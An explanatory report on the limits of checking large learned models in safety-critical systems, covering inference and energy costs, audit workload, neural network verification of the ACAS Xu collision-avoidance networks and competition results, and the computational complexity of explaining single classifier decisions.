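# Scaling complex AI models in safety-critical systems: interpretability, computing cost, energy use and the limits of auditing

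## What grows with a model, and what checking it costs

A machine-learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that a training process sets from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Aircraft makers, car companies and hospitals use such models, or plan to, for work in which a mistake can kill someone. Some of these models have a few thousand parameters, while the largest language models have more than a trillion.

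Many engineers think this size has drawbacks. For example, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that the dense connections that let deep neural networks fit almost any data also make them hard to understand and expensive to run. Others add that nobody could afford to examine every model thoroughly once organisations run hundreds of them. Whether these arguments hold depends on the kind of growth and the kind of checking involved.

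### Safety-critical systems and their evidence

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage. Flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems all qualify. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, examines what happens when such systems include learned components.

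Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they count a system as safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates. That level can be very low. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

Developers must gather most of the evidence that a system is safe before anyone uses it. The National Academies describe a procedure in which developers list the hazards, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, design safeguards, write safety requirements, and then test the finished system against them. In many industries, they assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. The rigour required depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Traffic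 lights may need only the lowest of four integrity levels, while a fly-by-wire aircraft needs the highest, with more redundancy and stricter testing.

Once the system is running, operators watch for anomalies and degradation, and most sector rules require the manufacturer or operator to control versions and to test and re-certify the system after a change. For learned components, the National Academies also want measurement built into the system and periodic re-evaluation by auditors. A learned model can get worse when the world around it changes, even if its software stays the same.

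Machine learning fits awkwardly into this procedure. A tester can compare a conventional component with its written specification, but a learned component is specified only by its training examples, which are always incomplete because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Machine-learning researchers also mostly score a component by itself, by its average accuracy on a benchmark, whereas safety engineers judge the whole system and worry about rare cases. Average accuracy can hide flaws in how a model reaches its answers. For example, one model that distinguished bears from dogs used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear.

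The best vision model the National Academies cite correctly labels 97 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. They contrast this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, drew the same contrast in a National Academies article on the study. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first measures errors per photograph, while safety standards usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation. A car that misreads one camera frame gets another a fraction of a second later, so a single error may not cause a dangerous failure.

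Even so, better training alone is unlikely to close a gap of that size, so the rest of the system has to make up the difference. If each detector erred 3 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would take six to bring the chance of all being wrong at once below one in a billion. Real detectors are not independent, since fog blinds every camera on the car, so engineers add radar and lidar, or make the vehicle slow down when the vision component reports low confidence.

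### Six words for understanding and checking

Suppose a hospital runs a model that predicts patient deterioration. Every hour, the model takes forty values from each inpatient's record, such as pulse, blood pressure, age and laboratory results, and outputs the probability that the patient will need intensive care within a day. A nurse gets an alert if the probability is above a threshold.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. A doctor can read the whole of a model that is a weighted sum of forty values on one page, but she cannot do this with a deep network of a million parameters. An explanation covers only why the model gave one output for one input, for example that a patient's score rose to 0.7 mainly because his blood pressure fell. Software can generate explanations for models that nobody can interpret.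 Seet and colleagues warn that an explanation that satisfies a human observer may still misdescribe what happened inside the model.

Formal verification proves mathematically that the model has a stated property for every input in a stated range. The hospital might want proof that, with everything else held fixed, a fall in blood oxygen never lowers the predicted risk. Such a proof would cover patients the hospital has never seen, but it wouldn't show whether the predictions are any good. Validation tests that by measuring on data whether the model performs well enough for its intended use and place of use. The hospital would compare last year's scores with what happened to the patients, both overall and for subgroups such as women over 65, because a good overall result can hide poor performance in a subgroup.

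Engineers use "verification" more broadly than this. The National Academies use it to mean checking whether a system meets its specification, which ordinary testing can do. They use "validation" to mean checking whether the system is the right one for its purpose. The two tend to be hard to separate for a learned model, because its specification consists of data.

An audit is a structured examination of a model or its use against stated criteria, done by people who did not build the model. Auditors of the deterioration model might repeat the validation and also ask whether nurses act on the alerts and who has authority to switch the model off. How much they can check depends heavily on their access to the model, which ranges from seeing only its outputs (black-box) to seeing its internal activations and weights (white-box).

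Monitoring is repeated measurement of the model's inputs, outputs or results after deployment. Each month, the hospital might count the alerts and calculate what share were followed by a real deterioration. The main purpose is to detect drift, a change over time in the data or setting that can make the model perform worse. For example, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Depth over breadth’* (April 2026), NYU Langone Health in New York retired a COVID-19 risk model that its clinicians had thought well of, because the disease had gone from a main cause of admission to a condition that patients admitted for other reasons happened to have.

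### Four meanings of "complex"

People who call a model complex may mean that it has many parameters, takes many inputs, performs many tasks, or is used in many copies and versions. In practice, these don't always increase together, and each requires different resources.

A model with more parameters needs more arithmetic and memory for each run, and proofs about it tend to be harder. The leading proof methods split a problem into cases, and the National Academies report that the computation required rises exponentially with the depth of splitting, which makes proofs difficult even for medium-sized image networks. They are more feasible for a collision-avoidance network with about 13,000 parameters.

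The more inputs a model has, the more data it takes to cover the situations that may arise. Forty values from a patient record are manageable, but a camera image has millions of pixels, and every image lies far from every other, so it is hard even to define what "covered by the training data" means. More inputs also mean more candidate reasons for each output, which makes outputs harder to explain.

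The more tasks a model can do, the more kinds of test a checker needs. The deterioration model makes one kind of prediction, which a checker can compare with what later happens. A general language model can draft a letter, summarise a record or suggest a dose, and no one can write a complete list of what it should do. The National Academies consider the conditions in which such models are used harder to characterise for safety than those of anything earlier.

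The difficulty of checking many copies and versions of a model has little to do with how the model works internally. The same small program in ten hospitals is used on ten patient populations, and one trained at a university hospital may make more errors among veterans or rural patients. A hospital with a hundred tiny models faces only this kind of difficulty.

### The arithmetic of running a model

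Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. Each pass through the model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, because each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the model adds the product to a running total (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). A language model makes one pass for every token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word.

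A network of 13,000 parameters therefore needs about 26,000 operations per output. A processor that performs a billion operations a second finishes in 26 microseconds. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, so the same processor would take 16 seconds per token.

Epoch AI, a research group, used the rule to estimate how much electricity GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, needs to produce an answer. The group assumed 100 billion parameters in use and an answer of 500 tokens, which gives 10¹⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at a tenth of its peak speed takes about one second to perform them and, with the overheads of the data centre, uses about 0.3 watt-hours. OpenAI has not published the parameter count, and other plausible assumptions give results between 0.1 and 4 watt-hours.

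A model with more parameters doesn't always need more computation per token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them per token, so it needs about 74 billion operations per token rather than the 1.3 trillion its total parameter count would suggest.

Long inputs add a cost of their own, because a language model also compares the tokens with one another. In the operation count of *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on a model that interprets heart traces, reading an input of T tokens costs roughly

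2pT + 4LdT²

operations, where p is the number of parameters in the model's main body, L the number of layers and d their width. The second term grows with the square of the input length. For 8 billion parameters in 32 layers of width 4,096, a common shape, it adds about 3 percent at 1,000 tokens and catches up with the first term at about 30,000. Epoch AI put a GPT-4o query with 10,000 tokens of input at around 2.5 watt-hours and one with 100,000 at almost 40, though better algorithms could bring those figures down a good deal.

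The computation needed for an answer depends on its length as well as the model's parameter count, so a buyer who knows only the parameter count can estimate the computation per token but not per answer. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) ran 19 open models on five sets of mathematics and science questions. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched the accuracy of models above 30 billion by reasoning at greater length, and still used less computation in total. Nearly all the models also used more computation on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right.

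### The arithmetic of checking

The effort of checking follows a different sum:

checking effort = models × sites × versions × cost of one check

An organisation that runs 50 models at 4 sites and puts 2 new versions of each into use every year would have 50 × 4 × 2 = 400 checks to do annually. If each check takes ten staff hours, the total is 4,000 hours, or a little over two full-time posts. At a hundred hours each, the work would fill more than twenty posts.

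The number of models is realistic. Universal Health Services, an American hospital chain, reported in Becker's Hospital Review that it had more than 50 AI applications in use, or thousands counting each facility's deployment separately or including pilots. NYU Langone runs 120 models and has another 153 in development. These totals include billing and paperwork tools that are unlikely to injure anyone, so an organisation that checked only its clinical models would have fewer to check. Andy Crowder of Advocate Health, another large system, also pointed out that hospitals have no common definition of what to count.

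The number of parameters affects the formula only through the cost of one check, and often has little effect on that. Comparing a year of risk scores with a year of patient outcomes takes about the same staff time whether the model has forty parameters or forty million. The number of parameters matters more for a proof or a study of the model's internals.

The multiplication also assumes that every site and every version needs its own complete check. This is plausible because patients differ between hospitals, and the National Academies caution that small changes to data, parameters or configuration can have very large effects on how a system behaves. But sites can share work, software can do part of it, and a minor update may need less than a full check. How much work this saves would have to be measured, as would the number of hours a real hospital audit takes.

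### The claim in four parts

The common complaint about large models bundles together four statements, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Growth harms interpretability. Seet and colleagues blame dense interconnection more than sheer size, which leaves room for models that are large and still legible.
2. Growth makes models harder to manage, in the sense of keeping track of versions, foreseeing what a change will do and noticing when a model has stopped working. The range of tasks and the number of copies may matter more here than parameters do.
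3. Growth raises computing and energy use. The operations rule supports this for each token or pass, given the parameters actually in use. It leaves open how large the amount is beside everything else that the car or the hospital consumes.
4. Growth makes thorough auditing of all deployed models unaffordable. Much hangs on "thorough" and "all", since an organisation that cannot pay for a deep examination of every model may be able to pay for a shallow check of each and a deep one of the few that could do the most harm.

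## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

As models grow, formal verification should become harder faster than other kinds of checking, because the number of cases in a proof can double with every unit in the network. For almost ten years, researchers have tested their methods on the same small networks, a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Because the networks have stayed the same while the tools improved, the results show unusually clearly how much computation a proof takes.

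### From a lookup table to 45 networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns of nearby traffic and helps pilots avoid it. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a different method. Engineers write a probabilistic model of an encounter between two aircraft, and a computer works out the best advisory for each situation. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives only horizontal advisories, meaning turns. Its developers first stored these in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports a concern that computers certified for use in aircraft would lack the memory for the table. The developers therefore trained neural networks to imitate it.

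The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

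Each network has six layers of 50 units between its inputs and outputs, 300 units in all, which gives it 13,305 parameters. The whole set has about 600,000 parameters. At four bytes each, these take up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

Replacing the table with a network saves memory but makes certification harder. The table has a finite number of entries, so a computer can check them all, but the network also produces an advisory for every point between them. Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Simulations on that scale support a statistical estimate of how often the system fails, but they can't rule out a bad advisory at an untested point.

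A proof can rule out bad outputs, provided that someone first defines which outputs are bad. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for this purpose, each of which combines a range of inputs with a requirement on the outputs. Property 1 covers an intruder at least 55,948 feet (17 kilometres) away and much slower than the drone, and requires that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a fixed limit. Property 3 covers an intruder straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching fast, and requires that "clear of conflict" never get the best score.

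### How a proof works

Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is "on" when its sum is positive and passes through unchanged, and "off" when its sum is negative and becomes zero. If an engineer knew in advance which units were on, the whole network would reduce to a weighted sum of its inputs, and linear programming, which is standard and fast, would find the largest value that any output could take. The problem is hard only because the engineer doesn't know which units will be on.

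A network with two units is enough to show the main techniques. Let x lie between −2 and 2, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(−x)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 3. The technique that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which calculates the range of possible values layer by layer. Since x is at most 2, h₁ is at most 2. Since −x is at most 2, h₂ is also at most 2, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to both equal 2, which would require x to be 2 and −2 at once.

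Splitting removes the contradiction. If x is zero or more, h₁ equals x and h₂ is zero, so y equals x and is at most 2. If x is negative, h₁ is zero and h₂ equals −x, so y is again at most 2. The two cases cover every input, so the true limit on y is 2.

A better bound is also possible without splitting. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 2)/2. So h₁ is at most (x + 2)/2 and h₂ is at most (2 − x)/2. When these bounds are added, x cancels, so the sum is at most 2. The best current tools rely mainly on keeping track of x in this way, which simple ranges don't do. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up, so the tools still have to split, but each split allows tighter lines, and many branches end early. Computer scientists call this combination branch and bound.

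A comparison in *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the tightness of the bounds matters. It tested several methods on property 3 for all 45 networks. The property holds for 42 of them. In the other three, the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would keep their vertical separation for at least another minute, so repeating the advisory is reasonable. A method with very loose bounds took 3 seconds and proved the property for 2 networks. A tighter approximation took 52 seconds and proved it for 29. An exact method took 1,371 seconds and determined whether the property holds for each of the 45.

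A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. But many units stay on, or stay off, for every input a property covers, and bound propagation detects this. Fixing one unit as on or off also tends to fix others in later layers.

Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues introduced, delays splitting as long as it can. It searches for a violation of the property, and if none can exist, the property holds. It extends the simplex method for linear programming by giving each unit two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after, and lets them be temporarily inconsistent. To check whether y in the small example can reach 1, the algorithm sets y and h₁ to 1 while x is still 0. Because ReLU(0) is 0, h₁ is inconsistent with x, so the algorithm raises x to 1. Then −x is −1, h₂ is correctly 0, and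 all the values are consistent, so the algorithm has found that y can reach 1 without needing to split.

If the question is whether y can reach 3, repairing one unit always breaks the other, so the repairs never end. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Here it would find a contradiction on both sides of the split, which proves that y cannot reach 3. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that once Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds determined the states of all the others.

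### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. More exactly, the NP-complete problem is to decide whether any input in the range violates the property. It belongs to the class NP because anyone who has such an input can confirm the violation by running the network once. It is as hard as anything in NP because a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three alternatives each. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can evaluate a clause:

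c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The output for each clause is 1 if at least one of its alternatives is true and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds up these outputs, and the formula has a solution exactly when the total can equal the number of clauses. A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also give a fast method for 3-SAT, and so for every problem in NP.

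So, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can verify every ReLU network in time polynomial in its size. But this is a worst-case result that covers all possible networks, including ones built to encode puzzles. A network that steers a drone may or may not be hard to verify, and a network with more parameters isn't necessarily harder to verify than one with fewer.

NP-completeness doesn't determine how slow the worst case is, either. Theorists estimated that using the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Combined with the encoding above, it implied that verifying some networks would take time exponential in their number of units. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), and Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n)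 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). Lower bounds for verification that assumed the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported. The NP-completeness result still holds, because the encoding doesn't depend on how quickly 3-SAT can be solved. Whether P equals NP is still open.

The refutation probably won't speed up the verification of real networks soon. A verifier would need to turn a network into a formula, the reverse of what the encoding does, by writing out the network's arithmetic bit by bit. For ACAS Xu, this would probably take millions of variables in place of 300 units. An algorithm that is less than exponential in millions of variables could still be far slower than branch and bound.

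### From days to seconds

Reluplex's success was only partial, but it was a large advance in 2017. In a test of eight simple problems with a four-hour limit on each, it solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. A commercial optimiser solved three, two leading general-purpose solvers solved none, and two others solved two each.

The ten properties were much harder to check. Katz and colleagues ran 171 queries in Reluplex, each testing one property on one network, and got answers to 166 after a total of about ten days of computing. For property 1, the 41 successful proofs took almost three hours each on average and 1.5 million splits in total, while the queries for four other networks timed out. Property 3 took about 11 minutes per network.

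Some checks found violations, but not all of these were faults in the networks. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. In this case the written requirement was wrong. A violation of property 8 revealed a real error, an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already hinted at the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

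These times are now out of date. In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. The 2026 competition included 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Three tools settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, mostly within a few seconds. Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds to prove property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" for a sufficiently distant intruder and had taken Reluplex 50 hours.

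Reluplex had been unable to resolve Property 7, which requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, took 0.4 seconds to find an input that violates this property.

The speed-up came partly from better hardware, since the leading tools now run on graphics processors, but much of it came from better algorithms. In 2020, Tran and colleagues compared methods on a single desktop computer and found that ReluVal, which propagates bounds and splits the input ranges, was already 68 times faster than Reluplex on property 3.

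α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 percent, across the 24 sets of problems in the competition's regular track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when its developers more than halved its running time on some control problems by adding a way to discard parts of the search early. The 94 percent is a poor guide to performance on large networks because almost a third of the questions concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters.

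### What makes a network hard to verify

In the results that Ladner and colleagues list for the winning tool, the success rate doesn't fall steadily as the number of parameters rises, so size alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability controller | 275 | 6 | about 30 seconds | 80 of 80 |
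| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
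| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The tool settled every question about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but fewer than two thirds of those about the vision transformers, which have about 70,000. One reason is that transformers use operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines. VGG-16 consists mostly of weighted sums and ReLUs, whereas a transformer also multiplies computed values by one another and divides by sums of exponentials.

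However, the contrast is partly due to how the questions were chosen. The VGG-16 questions start with changes to a single pixel and had a time limit twelve times as long. The organisers of the transformer set removed every question that a simple method could prove or for which a standard attack found a counterexample, so only difficult ones remained. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. Nobody knows the correct answers, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, so this result needs confirmation.

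The number of inputs matters because it can limit how many on/off patterns a network's units can form. Each unit in a layer divides the input space along a boundary, with the unit on at one side and off at the other. Fifty flat boundaries can cut a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, and the next layer can cut each piece again. Six layers therefore allow at most about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns in an ACAS Xu network, a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable combinations of on and off. With 3,072 inputs this limit disappears, because fifty boundaries can then produce every combination. When there are only a few inputs, a tool can also split their ranges directly instead of splitting on units, which is impractical for an image. Five tools had no trouble with the lattice networks, which have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

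Proving properties of a network can be hard even when it has few parameters. The stability controller has only 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, and all 36 of the winner's answers were counterexamples.

The difficulty of a proof can depend as much on the property as on the network. Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advisory of one ACAS Xu network. Around one of their test points, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could move by 0.01 and about four hours when it could move by 0.1. The difficulty also depends on how a network represents its function. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more units whose state is uncertain, which makes the same property harder to prove.

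Training is probably the factor that developers can influence most. One set of problems in the 2026 competition comes from six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained specifically to be verifiable. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, to check whether small changes to the pixels could change the answer. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, or 5 percent. The rate varied a great deal:

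| Training on CIFAR-10 images | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of up to 2/255 per pixel | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Changes of up to 2/255 per pixel | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Changes of up to 8/255 per pixel | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Changes of up to 8/255 per pixel | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

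Among the networks trained for small changes, widening the layers more than doubled the timeouts. Width made no difference to the networks trained for larger changes, which almost never timed out even though the property to be proved was stronger. But those networks were less accurate, misclassifying more than 40 percent of unchanged images. A developer can make a network easier to verify, but at present may have to accept a much less accurate one.

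Engineers can also save effort when they ask many related questions about one network. Most tools start each search from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues instead keep the conflicts from earlier searches, which are combinations of on and off states that proved impossible. A combination that is impossible for one range of inputs is also impossible for any narrower range inside it, so a later search within that range can skip it.

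This evidence weakens the claim that growth alone makes proofs computationally impractical, but it doesn't make proofs about large language models feasible. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them on purpose. Even VGG-16 is about sixty times smaller than a language model with 8 billion parameters. Verification also requires a property that can be written as a range of inputs and a condition on outputs. "Do not report clear of conflict when an aircraft is straight ahead" can be written this way, but nobody knows how to do the same for "give sound medical advice".

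### From a proved property to a safe flight

Property 3 shows how little a single proof may establish about safety. It applies only when the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, the intruder is flying at 960 or more, and they are at most 1,800 feet apart. At those speeds the aircraft meet in under a second. Even if the network advises a strong turn and the drone starts turning at once, it moves only about 20 feet sideways before they meet. The proof guarantees that the network doesn't report that all is well, but whether the aircraft miss each other depends on what the network advised ten or twenty seconds earlier, the turn that followed, and what the intruder did.

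To prove that no collision will happen, engineers have to analyse the network together with the aircraft it controls, step by step, because each advisory changes the network's next input. Katz and colleagues left this for later work and suggested combining their proofs with an existing analysis of an ACAS X lookup table, which had identified starting positions from which a collision can't happen.

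Tran and colleagues analysed a complete loop of this kind for a car. They trained a small network to control the car's speed and checked whether it would keep a safe distance, defined as 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel, for five seconds after the car in front braked. With a simplified model that ignored friction, the system was safe as long as the car in front had started at 27 metres per second or more. When they added a very small friction term to the model and kept the same network, the system became unsafe at every starting speed they tried. They had trained the network with the frictionless model, and a proof based on that model would have given false confidence about a real car.

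Another gap is that proofs about networks usually treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) argue in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that engineers must therefore also prove that the program running the network is correct, including its rounding.

Verification tools round numbers and contain bugs. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, constructed problems whose answers they knew in advance. They found that widely used verifiers had several faults in handling numerical tolerances, as well as a programming bug. The tolerable risk for an aircraft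 is so small that an error in the verifier could easily be more likely than the failure the proof is supposed to exclude.

### Verifiers and proofs written by AI

Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, is largely the work of an AI system. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner. The same group's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh, but it ran without a graphics processor and entered only about half of the problem sets. If two people can produce a leading verifier in two months, the effort needed to adapt verifiers to new kinds of network should fall quickly.

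Vibecheck's makers didn't write it line by line, which raises the question of whether its proofs can be trusted. Its record is good so far. Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it, compared with 94 wrong or unsupported answers for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. But the competition catches a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so an error on a question that the other tools can't solve could go unnoticed. The organisers' long-term goal is to require each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. People would then need to trust only the checker, so it would matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

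Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be extremely slow. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Similar proofs could cover the code of a verifier or the code that does the arithmetic in an ACAS Xu network, and the latter would answer much of Manino and colleagues' concern. But because these proofs cover program code and not learned weights, they would not establish that the network's 13,305 parameters produce the correct turn.

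In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the physicist Max Tegmark draws the more radical conclusion that developers should stop assuming they will deploy the neural network itself. They could have a powerful network write an ordinary program and a proof that the program is correct, then deploy the program. Tegmark reported that AI systems succeeded at such tasks 27 percent of the time in the language Lean, 44 percent in Rust and 82 percent in Dafny, and he expected the rates to rise quickly.

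Proving a network's properties seems realistic for collision avoidance, because the developers of ACAS Xu already had a mathematical model of an encounter and a table of advisories, and lacked only a compact way to store the table. It is much harder to see how this would work for a camera that has to recognise pedestrians, because the proof would need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and nobody can write one.

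## Explaining a single decision of a classifier

A proof about a network covers a whole range of inputs, but a doctor usually wants something narrower, such as why a model recommended intensive care for her patient. For some models, explaining one decision is easier than proving something about all of them, but for a neural network it can be harder. The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to how hard its decisions are to explain.

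### Three questions about one patient

Suppose a simple model takes three yes-or-no inputs. It gives 2 points for low blood oxygen, 1 for low blood pressure and 1 for confusion, and recommends intensive care if the total is 2 or more. A patient with all three signs scores 4, so the model recommends intensive care. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied three questions about decisions like this in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*.

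One way to explain a decision is to find the fewest inputs that would have to change to flip it. If the patient's oxygen were normal, she would still score 2 and the model would still admit her. If her blood pressure were normal too, she would score 1 and the model would not admit her, so the smallest change that flips the decision involves two inputs.

Another question is which inputs guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the rest. These inputs form a sufficient set, and smaller sets are more informative for the doctor. We can find the smallest by hand by checking sets in order of size. Fixing no inputs isn't sufficient, because a patient with no signs scores 0. Fixing only low blood pressure or only confusion isn't sufficient either, because a patient with no other sign scores 1. Low oxygen gives 2 points by itself, so it is sufficient, and no smaller set is. Low blood pressure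 and confusion are also sufficient together, and neither can be dropped. A search that starts with all three signs and discards whatever it can will end at this pair if it discards low oxygen first.

The last question is how many combinations of the remaining inputs, called completions, lead to the same decision when some inputs are fixed. If only low blood pressure is fixed, oxygen and confusion can combine in four ways, and three of them lead to admission. This means a 75 percent probability of admission only if the four combinations are equally common, which is unlikely among real patients.

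Three yes-or-no inputs allow eight possible patients, few enough to list by hand. Forty would allow about 1.1 trillion, so an algorithm has to use the model's structure.

### Which models give quick answers

Barceló and colleagues compared linear models, decision trees and multilayer networks of ReLU units like those in ACAS Xu. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, as the points system does. A decision tree is a flowchart of tests. The results also cover decision diagrams, in which branches can rejoin. In the table, "fast" means the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

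| Question | Decision tree or diagram | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | fast | fast | hard (NP-complete) |
| Is this particular set sufficient? | fast | fast | hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | hard (NP-complete) | fast | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many completions give this decision? | fast | hard to count (#P-complete) | hard to count (#P-complete) |

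For a linear model, an algorithm can rank the inputs by how strongly each supports the decision. Flipping inputs in that order finds the smallest change that reverses the decision, and fixing them in that order finds the smallest set that guarantees it. Counting how many combinations of weights reach the threshold is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard only when the weights have many digits. When the weights are small whole numbers, as in most clinical scores, a running tally gives the exact count quickly. A good approximation is quick for any linear model, but for neural networks even approximating the count is hard.

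An algorithm can count completions in a tree by working upwards from the ends of the branches, but finding the smallest sufficient set is harder. The tests along a patient's path always form a sufficient set, though a smaller one may exist. For example, a tree for the points system could test blood pressure and then confusion, and these two results could lead to admission without a test of the patient's oxygen, which would have been enough by itself. This may matter little in practice, because an algorithm can quickly find a sufficient set from which nothing more can be dropped, as Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) point out in *Hard to Explain*.

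Checking that a set of inputs is sufficient to determine a neural network's decision is a verification problem, because it requires a proof that no values of the other inputs change the output. Finding the smallest sufficient set means doing many such checks, so explaining a decision can be harder than verifying a property.

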